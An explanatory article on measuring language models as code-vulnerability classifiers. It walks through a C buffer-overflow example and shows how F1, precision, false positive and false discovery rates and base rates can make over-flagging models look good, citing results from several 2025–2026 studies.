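# How reliable are language models at judging whether code is vulnerable, and where do their errors come from?

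## What the classifier is asked and how its answers are counted

Software vulnerability detection means finding flaws in a program that an attacker could exploit. Engineers do this by reading the code, testing whether unexpected input breaks the program, and using scanning tools that look for known mistakes. In the past few years, large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have joined these methods. In the simplest setup, a researcher shows the model one piece of code and asks whether it is "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 156 studies that use this yes-or-no format, more than use any other.

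A yes-or-no answer is easy to mark right or wrong, which is probably part of its appeal. How useful the resulting scores are depends on what the researcher gave the model and how they counted its answers.

### Vulnerabilities, records, types and patches

*Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, which keeps the public register of known vulnerabilities, has a stricter definition. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) also require that exploiting the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or breaks a security policy. The first three harms mean, respectively, that someone reads data they should not see, alters it, or puts the system out of action. A menu that lets a stranger read other people's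 mail is therefore a vulnerability, while a misspelt menu is only a bug.

Each entry in the register is a CVE record. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each record contains an identifier, a short description and references to reports or advisories. Organisations authorised by the program, often the makers of the affected product, assign the identifiers, and under the rules they should have reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists.

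A CWE type is more general than a CVE record. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of numbered kinds of mistake, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance in a specific product. One CWE entry can therefore apply to many CVE records, and one CVE record can also fall under more than one CWE type. *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 flaw (CVE-2021-44228) that the US National Vulnerability Database files under both improper input validation (CWE-20) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400).

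A security patch is a code change that removes a vulnerability. Developers save their changes in commits, which record the lines removed and added, so anyone with access to a project's history can recover the code from before and after a patch. To build most test sets for language models, researchers find a commit that fixed a known vulnerability and label the old version "vulnerable" and the new one "safe". They assume these labels are correct, but some are wrong.

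### One function, before and after its fix

A function is a named block of code that does one job. The function below is slightly adapted from an example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, the catalogue entry for the classic buffer overflow. It is written in C, a language in which the programmer manages memory by hand. C and its descendant C++ account for half of the studies that Sheng and colleagues reviewed.

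```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The second line reserves a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for 24 characters, and the third copies the name into it. C ends a piece of text with an extra zero character, so a name of up to 23 characters fits. The code doesn't check the name's length, and `strcpy` copies until it reaches the end of the name, so it writes a longer name past the end of the buffer into memory that may hold something else. Such overflows generally crash the program, and MITRE warns that attackers can often use them to run their own code.

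MITRE lists several remedies, among them rejecting input that does not meet the program's requirements. Applied here, that takes three more lines:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[24];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) {
        return;
    }
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

If the name has 24 characters or more, the function stops before it copies anything. The risky-looking call to `strcpy` remains but is now harmless. The two versions share nearly all their text, so researchers use such pairs to test whether a model's verdict depends on the flaw itself.

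Even the first version is a vulnerability only if an outsider can influence the name. If the rest of the program always passes in a short name that the developer typed, the weakness is real but cannot be exploited. A reader who sees only `greet` cannot tell which situation applies.

### What the model receives and what the scorer reads

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, put 68 models through one fixed procedure and published the full prompt. They give the model the role of a security vulnerability analyst and ask it to decide whether a function contains a memory-safety or other security vulnerability. The reply must begin with a line that reads exactly "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". The model must then briefly give either the kind of bug, the rule the code breaks and the path by which it does so,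 or the reason the function is safe. The prompt ends with a one-sentence request to analyse the function, followed by the function's text. The model sees no calling code or description of the project.

For the first version of `greet`, a good reply would contain the line "Verdict: vulnerable" and a rationale such as "buffer overflow, because the code copies the name without checking that it fits in 24 characters."

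A small program extracts the verdict by taking the first verdict line after any visible reasoning. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran each function three times, with moderate randomness in the model's output, and kept the majority answer. They recorded ties and missing verdicts as separate outcomes. When they capped replies at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of its replies. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, the share fell to zero. Ministral-3-8B, a small model, put its verdict word in bold, and the extraction program, which expected plain text, missed the answer on 14.1% of functions.

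Missing answers are weak evidence of how well a model understands security, but they can still affect its score. Counting them all as "not vulnerable" marks the model wrong on every vulnerable function it left unanswered and right on every safe one.

A second language model can instead read the whole reply and report its conclusion. When replies contained a verdict line, the three open judge models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tried agreed with it on a median of 96.8% to 99.9% of replies per model. When the line was missing, the judges nearly always gave a verdict anyway, split roughly evenly between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". In one check, a judge answered "not vulnerable" for all 86 completely empty replies. Requiring a verdict line and reading it with a simple program seems safer, provided the researcher also publishes how often the line was missing.

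### The four outcomes and the scores built on them

Each function's label and verdict can combine in four ways. This table uses invented counts for a test of 200 functions, of which 40 are vulnerable and 160 are safe.

| | Verdict "vulnerable" | Verdict "not vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is vulnerable** | true positive: 30 | false negative, or miss: 10 |
| **Code is safe** | false positive, or false alarm: 20 | true negative: 140 |

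False positives take up users' time with examining sound code and, if they are frequent, make users trust later warnings less. A false negative leaves an exploitable flaw in the program, and people may not check the code again because the classifier judged it safe.

Every standard score is a fraction made from these four numbers.

| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (30 + 140) / 200 = 0.85 |
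| Precision | share of "vulnerable" verdicts that are right | 30 / (30 + 20) = 0.60 |
| Recall | share of vulnerable code that the model flags | 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67 |
| False positive rate | share of safe code that the model flags | 20 / (20 + 140) = 0.125 |
| False discovery rate | share of alarms that are false | 20 / (30 + 20) = 0.40 |
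| Flag rate | share of all code that the model flags | (30 + 20) / 200 = 0.25 |

Accuracy depends heavily on what share of the test examples are vulnerable. A model that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right on 160 of these 200 functions, an accuracy of 0.80, but would find no vulnerabilities. Sheng and colleagues cite a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 that reached 99% accuracy on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the contracts were vulnerable.

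A model that flags more code will usually catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms, so precision tends to fall as recall rises. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. With a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.90, the ordinary average is 0.50 and F1 is 0.18. F1 can also be computed from the counts, as twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. With 30 true positives, 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, F1 is 60 / (60 + 20 + 10), or 0.67. The formula leaves out the true negatives, 140 in this case, so a model that flags almost everything can still get a respectable F1.

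The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count false alarms. The false positive rate divides them by all the safe code, and the false discovery rate divides them by all the alarms. The same 20 false alarms therefore give a false positive rate of 12.5% (20 of 160 pieces of safe code) and a false discovery rate of 40% (20 of 50 alarms). The false discovery rate matters more to a developer working through a list of warnings, because it is the share of those warnings that are wrong.

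Sheng and colleagues also recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient when one kind of code greatly outnumbers the other in a test. It uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the labels. In the example it is about 0.58.

### Naming the type, finding the line, searching the project

Some studies ask for the CWE type as well as the verdict, and the literature review counts 90 of them. In *MulVul* (2026), a detection system built on language models, the possible answers are "non-vulnerable" plus a list of CWE types arranged under broader categories. The model may return several types because real code can have several flaws. These answers are harder to score than yes-or-no verdicts, which don't depend on the type. For `greet` the right answer is CWE-120, but CWE-119, the broader entry above it in the catalogue, is hardly wrong. Human labels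 can be unreliable too. MITRE notes signs that people choose CWE-120 merely because its text mentions "buffer overflow", although it covers only copying without a size check.

A verdict also doesn't show where the flaw is. In `greet`, the flaw is in the line with `strcpy`, but a model that answered "vulnerable" and blamed the `printf` line would still be counted as correct. A user would soon find the real flaw in a five-line function, but would still have most of the work to do in a five-hundred-line one.

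When a model searches a whole project, nobody has picked out the function in advance, and the flaw may lie in how several files work together. Sheng and colleagues consider function-level test sets not very practical because real vulnerabilities usually involve more than one function. In a whole-project search, there is no agreed list of everything that is safe, so nobody can count true negatives or calculate accuracy and the false positive rate. Precision can still be calculated if someone checks every report, but recall can be measured only against flaws that are already known.

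AI has had its most visible success in searching for vulnerabilities. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVE records for the year by 14 November 2026, against 48,150 for all of 2025, and that Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the current flow to AI-assisted search. These tools therefore find many real flaws. The totals don't measure error rates, though, because they should exclude false alarms and don't show how many flaws the tools missed.

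### Prompted models, fine-tuned models and static analysers

A prompted model is already trained, and its internal numbers, or weights, stay fixed. The user steers it only through the text of the request, which is why *MulVul* optimises the prompt. The same model can write a poem or judge whether `greet` is vulnerable, and it can explain its verdict in words.

Fine-tuning means further training on examples of one task. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) uses "large language model" only for models driven by prompts, and puts the smaller models that researchers usually fine-tune for classification in a separate group. A typical smaller model is CodeBERT, which has 125 million weights. It might be fine-tuned on Devign, a set of 27,318 C functions, of which 12,460 are labeled "vulnerable". Such a classifier usually returns a number, and the user chooses the threshold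 above which it counts as an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. The weak point of these classifiers is their training data. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier studies in which they relied on regularities in the dataset. Large models can also be fine-tuned, so the boundary between the two groups is not sharp.

A static analyser is a program that checks code against rules without running it, and it contains no language model. A crude rule might warn about every `strcpy`, and it would flag both versions of `greet`. A better one tracks the data and warns only when nothing limits its length before the copy, so it would flag the first version and clear the second. MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective against this weakness and considers detection more mature for buffer errors than for most others. However, the tools generally don't factor in the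 setting in which a program runs. MITRE gives the example of a warning about an overflow triggered by command-line input in a program with no special privileges, which may be correct about the code but not worth investigating.

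## How F1 rewards a model that flags almost everything

Suppose two models are tested on 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones. The first labels every function vulnerable. The second flags 50 of the vulnerable functions and 10 of the safe ones. A developer could use the second model, which finds half of the flaws and raises few false alarms. The first is useless because its answer is the same whatever the code contains.

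F1 is calculated from true positives, false positives and misses. The flag-everything model has an F1 of 200 / (200 + 100 + 0), or 0.67, and the selective model has an F1 of 100 / (100 + 10 + 50), or 0.625. The flag-everything model has the higher F1 even though it is useless, but its accuracy is lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.70 for the selective model.

The 90 safe functions that the selective model cleared do not count toward its F1, while its 50 misses lower it. On a balanced test (half vulnerable, half safe), a model with recall r and false positive rate f has an F1 of 2r / (1 + r + f). This is higher than the 0.67 a model gets by flagging everything only if r is greater than (1 + f) / 2. With a false positive rate of 10%, a model must find more than 55% of the vulnerabilities to beat one that flags everything, and even with no false positives it must find more than half.

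### The F1 of a random guesser

The same arithmetic gives the F1 of a program that does not look at the code at all. Suppose it flags each function with probability p, as if by tossing a weighted coin, on a test with n vulnerable and n safe functions. On average it flags pn of the vulnerable functions, which are its true positives. It flags the same share of the safe ones, so it also has pn false positives. It misses the remaining (1 − p)n vulnerable functions. Putting these into the formula gives:

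F1 = 2pn / (2pn + pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

The n cancels, so F1 doesn't depend on the size of the test. It rises with p, the share of functions the guesser flags. A guesser that flags 10% of functions has an F1 of about 0.17, one that flags half has 0.50, and one that flags 90% has 0.64. At p = 1, F1 reaches 0.67, the same as the flag-everything model. Flagging 90% of functions instead of 10% nearly quadruples F1, but accuracy stays at 0.50 because the guesser is right on a share p of the vulnerable half and 1 − p of the safe half.

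F1 also rewards flagging functions the model is unsure about. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of vulnerable functions. Each extra flag adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the function is vulnerable. An extra flag therefore raises F1 on average whenever the chance that the function is vulnerable is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.60, that means any chance above 30%. On a balanced test, a function about which the model has no information has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, so flagging it raises F1 on average. A researcher who adjusts a prompt or threshold to get the best F1 on such a test will tend to get a model that flags whenever it is in doubt.

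### F1 and flag rate on real pairs of functions

Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether this happens in practice by running seven models on six sets of before-and-after pairs. Five of the sets were already public, and they assembled the sixth themselves. F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.68 across the 42 combinations of model and set.

They then compared the ranking by F1 with two other rankings, using a rank correlation, which is +1 when two orders agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions of a function, but only +0.16 (95% interval −0.16 to +0.46) with pair-correct, the share of pairs in which the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. The same seven models recur in all six sets, so the 42 results are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, but the gap between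 the two correlations is wide.

The formula for the random guesser makes individual scores easier to interpret. For six of the models that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran on 1,000 pairs from their own dataset, the table compares the model's F1 with that of a random guesser with the same flag rate.

| Model | Flag rate | F1 of a coin with that flag rate | F1 of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHat-V1-7B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
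| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

DeepHat, a small open model tuned for security work, flagged both functions as vulnerable in 99.3% of pairs. Grok 4.3, xAI's commercial model, had the highest pair-correct score of the seven main models on this set. Yet both have an F1 of 0.667 to three decimal places. Only their distance from coin-flip performance separates them, at zero for DeepHat and 0.09 for Grok.

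Older papers have the same problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk point to the results table for Vul-RAG, a detection system that looks up knowledge about past flaws. The best F1 in that table, 0.67, comes from guessing that every function is vulnerable, which cannot get any pair right. On JitVul, another set of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an F1 of 66% but got about 1% of pairs right.

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, collected results for about a dozen methods on 435 pairs from PrimeVul, a widely used set of real functions and their repaired versions. The highest F1, 65.0%, came from GPTLens running on the older model GPT-3.5. GPTLens has several copies of a language model debate the verdict, and it flagged 93.8% of the vulnerable functions and 94.7% of the repaired ones. A fine-tuned CodeBERT flagged 9.7% of the vulnerable functions and 10.1% of the repaired ones, and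 its F1 was 16.1%. Both were about as accurate as guessing, at 49.5% and 49.8%, but GPTLens had four times the F1 because it flagged more functions. Fang and colleagues' own system had an F1 of only 53.8%, although it got more pairs right than any other method in their comparison.

### Baselines on the OWASP Benchmark

The OWASP Benchmark is a synthetic Java test suite, so its safe cases are not repaired versions of real flaws. OWASP, a software security non-profit, built each case around one deliberate weakness that is either real or a false positive. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes the cases as simple web programs with flaws inserted by hand. Version 1.2 has 1,415 vulnerable cases and 1,325 safe ones, so a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.681.

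In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on the whole suite zero-shot, meaning with instructions but no examples or extra training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B flagged every vulnerable case and all but 8 of the 1,325 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.682. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cleared about a quarter of the safe cases and had higher accuracy (0.543 against 0.519) but a lower F1 (0.653).

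Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic C and C++ code and tested it again on the Java cases. After about 3,100 training examples, its false positive rate had risen from 76% to 87%. After two passes through about 70,700 examples it was 100%, meaning the model flagged all the safe code as vulnerable. F1 went from 0.653 to 0.688 and then to 0.681, so someone looking only at F1 would think training had helped a little.

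Models that reason at length before they answer did much better. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the suite and published figures for the best ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.87 and o3-mini reached 0.86. (The text calls the second model o3, but the table lists o3-mini.) GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74. CodeLlama, in tenth place, had an F1 of 0.68, no better than flagging everything, and the twelve models below it presumably did no better.

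Johnson and colleagues do not give false positive rates, but they can be calculated from precision and recall if the models saw the full suite. GPT-5 would have flagged about 30% of the safe cases and o3-mini about 21%. So o3-mini raised noticeably fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities, and its F1 was marginally lower.

OWASP's scorecards use Youden's index instead of F1. The index is recall minus the false positive rate, multiplied by 100. A tool with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 93, and a tool that flags everything scores 0. On this scale, Llama 3.1 8B scores less than 1 and Qwen3-8B about 7, while GPT-5 and o3-mini both score nearly 70. These scores are weak evidence about performance on real projects because the test programs are short and artificial, and models may have been trained on the cases, since OWASP publishes the answer key.

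### A 150-sample test and the company behind its winner

By 2026 the leading models did much better than guessing on some tests, but F1 could still hide large differences in false alarms. In a May 2026 test, reported in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues gave six general-purpose models and one specialised security model 78 vulnerable and 72 safe samples of C, Java and Python code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each flagged 103 of the 150 samples. Sonnet flagged 72 vulnerable samples and 31 safe ones, while Gemini flagged 70 vulnerable samples and 33 safe ones.

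These counts give respectable F1 scores of 0.80 for Sonnet and 0.77 for Gemini 3 Flash, even though both models flagged over 40% of the safe code. Dahiya and colleagues report lower figures, 0.742 and 0.714, which match macro-F1, the average of the usual F1 and a second F1 that treats "safe" as the class to find. Macro-F1 includes true negatives, so it penalizes over-flagging more, and it is not comparable with an ordinary F1 from another paper.

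Ordinary F1 also makes two better models look almost identical. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 scores 0.837 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.833, but Codex raised 11 false alarms and Gemini raised 20. Gemini's score is nearly as high because it found six more vulnerabilities.

The specialised model, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, ranked first, with 66 vulnerabilities found and 7 false alarms. Dahiya and colleagues work for SuperIntel, the company that built it, and they argue that security needs specialised models. Their test code comes from an outside benchmark, which reduces the room for bias. But their model judged 131 of the 150 samples correctly and Codex judged 125, and a lead of six samples could easily be chance. An independent test with more samples would be better evidence than this ranking.

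### Tests that contain no safe code

If a test contains only vulnerable code, false positives are impossible. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (April 2026) asked four models whether each function was vulnerable, using 509 real vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. The test included no safe functions, so precision was 1.0 by construction and accuracy equaled recall.

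When every function in a test set is vulnerable, there can be no false positives, so F1 depends only on recall (r) and equals 2r / (1 + r). Gemini 3 Flash flagged 402 of the 408 vulnerable functions it was given on their own and got an F1 of 0.99. Flagging every function would get 1.00, and flagging three in four at random would get about 0.86, the same as GPT-4.1 Mini.

The design also makes changes in the score hard to interpret. When Lira and colleagues added the code of the functions that the target function calls, the share of the same 237 functions that GPT-4.1 Mini flagged fell from 74% to 54%. The extra code may have confused the model, or it may have made the model less likely to flag code in general, in which case false alarms might have fallen too. The test set has no safe functions, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

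There is some evidence that the verdicts were not random. One practitioner graded a sample of the explanations, and 228 of Gemini 3 Flash's 237 got full marks for naming the right type of flaw, place and cause. The model could still describe nonexistent flaws in safe code just as fluently, but the study included no safe functions, so it could not have detected this. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot measure false positives, and they warn against extending their results to balanced datasets.

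### What other scores add

The two imaginary models from the start of the section show what each of the common alternatives reveals.

| Score | Flag-everything model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Recall minus false positive rate | 0 | 0.40 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 (by convention) | 0.44 |

Accuracy gives a model credit for correctly clearing safe code, so a model that guesses on a balanced test scores about 50%, however often it flags code. When nearly all the code is safe, F1 is the better guide. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives an example in which one piece of code in 100 is vulnerable. A model that calls everything secure is 99% accurate, but its F1 is 0.

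The false positive rate directly measures how often a model flags safe code. It should be reported with recall, because a model that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. On PrimeVul, CodeBERT had a false positive rate of only 10%, but its recall was also only 10%.

The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

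Here TP and TN are the true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives. The selective model's coefficient is (50 × 90 − 10 × 50) / √(60 × 100 × 100 × 140), or 0.44. For the flag-everything model, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and researchers usually set the coefficient to 0. According to *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020), the coefficient is high only if a classifier does well on all four counts, whereas a high F1 mainly requires many true positives.

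No single number is enough to rank the models. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues for expected cost over the Matthews coefficient. To calculate expected cost, a researcher assigns a weight to each kind of error and averages the weighted errors over all verdicts. The ranking then depends on weights that readers can see and dispute.

### The case for F1

F1 is useful when true negatives can't be counted, as in a search through a whole project. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) also recommends it where true negatives matter relatively little. For example, someone who wants a list of flaws to fix may not care how many harmless functions the model left off, as long as the list is mostly right and mostly complete.

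A stronger argument is that misses may do far more harm than false alarms. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders overlooked, while a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. On this view F1 is, if anything, too lenient towards misses. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) therefore recommends F3, a variant of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. With precision P and recall R, F3 is 10PR / (9P + R). The paper compares a scanner with 90% recall and 30% precision to one with 40% recall and 90% precision. F3 is 0.75 for the first and 0.42 for the second, while F1 reverses the order, with 0.45 for the first and 0.55 for the second.

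In Pellew and Raza's benchmark of 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects, the winner depended on the choice of score. Kolega.Dev, a scanner they develop, led on F3 with 73.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7. Sonnet led on F1, by 60.9 to 52.4. They disclose the conflict of interest and have released their labels, results and scoring code, so others can recompute the rankings.

The benchmark also includes 120 traps, pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Scoring with F3 requires such a check because F3 weights recall heavily, which favors models that flag almost everything. On the balanced test of 200 functions, F3 is 0.91 for the flag-everything model and 0.52 for the selective one, a much wider gap than with F1.

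Whether the flag-everything model deserves its higher F1 depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss does c times as much harm. On the 200 functions, the flag-everything model does 100 units of harm through its false alarms. The selective model does 10 units through its false alarms and 50c through its misses. Flagging everything does less harm once c is above 1.8, which is plausible for serious flaws, but a team can review all 200 functions without a model. The break-even value of c also depends on the share of functions that are vulnerable. If only 1% were, or 100 in 10,000, flagging everything would be better only if a miss did more than about 178 times as much harm as a false alarm.

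## Why most alarms are false when vulnerable code is rare

A balanced test, in which half of the code is vulnerable, makes a classifier's alarms look more reliable than they would be in a real program, where most functions are not vulnerable. Even if a model wrongly flags only a small share of those functions, there are so many of them that its false alarms can outnumber its correct ones.

In an example from *SAGA* (2026), a paper on static analysis, a tool checks 10 vulnerable and 10 safe pieces of code and flags 9 of the vulnerable ones and 2 of the safe ones. Its precision is 9/11, or 82%. If there were 90 safe pieces instead of 10 and the tool erred at the same rate, it would raise 18 false alarms and its precision would fall to 9/27, or 33%.

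The share of code that is vulnerable is called the base rate, or prevalence. People tend to ignore it when they judge how much a warning means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. For a base rate b, a recall r and a false positive rate f, the formula is:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all code that the model flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. The relation is simpler in odds, because an alarm multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by r / f. If a model flags vulnerable code twice as often as safe code, an alarm doubles the odds. Odds of 1 to 100 before the alarm are still only 1 to 50 after it.

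### 4,031 alarms for 283 vulnerabilities

*Cyber-JEV* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns the probability that a function is vulnerable, with no written explanation. The test had 7,270 functions from 57 open-source projects, of which 322 (4.4%) were vulnerable. At its default threshold, a probability above one half, Jev raised 4,031 alarms, of which 283 were correct and 3,748 were false. It missed 39 vulnerable functions and correctly cleared 3,200 safe ones.

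Jev's recall is therefore 88% and its precision 7%, which gives an F1 of 0.13. Its false positive rate is 3,748 out of 6,948, or 54%. On a balanced set with the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would be about 0.73. The next table applies the formula to other base rates, for Jev and for a hypothetical model with the same recall and far fewer false alarms.

| Share of code that is vulnerable | Precision at Jev's false positive rate (54%) | Precision at a false positive rate of 5% |
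|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 4.4% | 7% | 45% |
| 24% | 34% | 85% |
| 50% | 62% | 95% |

If 4.4% of the code is vulnerable, a model with Jev's recall would need a false positive rate of about 4% for half of its alarms to be correct. If 1% is vulnerable, the rate would have to be below 0.9%.

An alarm from Jev raises the chance that a function is vulnerable from 4.4% to 7.0%, and a clearance lowers it to 1.2%. These verdicts are some help in deciding which functions to read first, but not much help to someone who must read 4,031 of them.

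Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model from Alibaba and compared it with Jev at the same number of alarms. Their model found 306 vulnerabilities and Jev found 283, but their model's precision was only 7.6%. Even a model that found all 322 vulnerable functions would have had a precision of only 8.0% with 4,031 alarms. Raising precision requires fewer alarms, which lowers recall. When Zhao and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of the safe code, Jev found 7 vulnerabilities and raised 58 false alarms, while their model found 33 and raised 69. About a third of their model's alarms were then correct, but it missed nine in ten vulnerabilities.

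### Two rates with similar names

Jev's false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false, is 93%, while its false positive rate is 54%. The false discovery rate can also be the lower of the two. In *Sifting the Noise*, the static analyser CodeQL flagged 904 of the 1,325 safe cases in the OWASP Benchmark, a false positive rate of 68%, but only 40% of its alarms were false. Half of the benchmark's cases are vulnerable, so many of CodeQL's alarms were correct.

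Studies often call the false discovery rate the "false positive rate." Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports an experiment in which two coding agents, programs that let a language model search files and run commands, looked for flaws in 11 large Python web applications. Researchers at Semgrep, which sells code scanners, checked all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, raised 330 alarms, of which 46 were real. Semgrep reports a "true positive rate" of 14% and a "false positive rate" of 86% for Claude Code, but these figures are its precision and false discovery rate.

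Claude Code's false positive rate is unknown, as in any search of a whole project. If the applications contained 20,000 safe functions, its 284 false alarms would give a rate of about 1.4%. Claude Code probably flags safe code less readily, although comparing Semgrep's 86% with Jev's 54% would suggest the opposite.

### Alarms on 24 live projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues ran newer agents on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects that are still maintained, including sections of the Linux kernel, the editor Vim and the build server Jenkins. In each one, the agents looked for one type of weakness that had been found there before. OpenAI's Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without internet search.

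| Agent | Code | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | C/C++ | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Codex | Java | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| Claude Code | C/C++ | 54 | 40 | 74% |
| Claude Code | Java | 77 | 63 | 82% |

Codex did far better than any other tool in the study. Across all the tools, which included conventional static analysers and specialised detectors built on language models, 5,896 of the 6,442 alarms that Li and colleagues examined (92%) were false.

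The counts behind Codex's percentages are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 28% for 2 false alarms out of 22, and about 16% to 53% for 7 out of 22, so the gap between C/C++ and Java could be chance. The gap between the two agents, with 9 false alarms out of 44 for Codex and 103 out of 131 for Claude Code, is too wide to be chance.

Li and colleagues think that effort per alarm helps explain this gap. Codex made 1,415 tool calls, such as opening a file or searching for a name, which is 32 for each alarm. Claude Code made 2,702, or 21 for each alarm. This is weak evidence, because Claude Code made nearly twice as many calls in total. Codex has the higher ratio only because it raised a third as many alarms, so the ratio may just reflect that it reports less. The agents also ran on different models. Cost per alarm is similarly misleading, because Codex cost more for each alarm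 ($2.93 against $1.77) but less for each alarm labelled real (about $3.70 against $8.30).

In the three projects where the agents looked for code injection, a weakness that lets an attacker's input run as code, Claude Code raised 12 alarms and Codex raised one. All 13 were false, and no other tool in the study raised a correct alarm in those projects. If the projects contain no such flaw, any alarm would be false, no matter which tool raised it.

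### Who labelled the alarms

The percentages depend on labels that Codex produced. Li and colleagues gave Codex each alarm, including its own, along with the project's code, and had it judge whether the alarm was real. If Codex misread the code when it raised an alarm, it may misread it the same way when it reviews the alarm, which would make Codex look better than it is.

People then checked 621 of the labels and found 94.4% correct. For each tool in each project, they checked up to five alarms labelled real and up to five labelled false. Codex never had more than five of either kind in one project, so the check should have covered all 44 of its alarms. This removes much of the worry about Codex grading its own alarms, but the 94.4% is for all tools combined, and the checkers may have leaned towards Codex's labels if they could see them.

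About 35 of the checked labels were wrong. If five of those errors were false alarms from Codex that it had labelled real, its false discovery rate would rise from 20% to 32%, still far below Claude Code's 79%. The label errors therefore seem unlikely to change the ranking of the two agents, but the 9% figure looks unreliable.

A bigger gap is that nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the 24 projects contain, so recall can't be measured. An agent can therefore get a low false discovery rate by reporting only the findings it is surest of. Codex raised no alarms in six of the projects, but it still had more alarms labelled real than Claude Code did (35 of 44, against 28 of 131). On a separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities, where recall can be measured, Claude Code found more, with 192 to Codex's 165.

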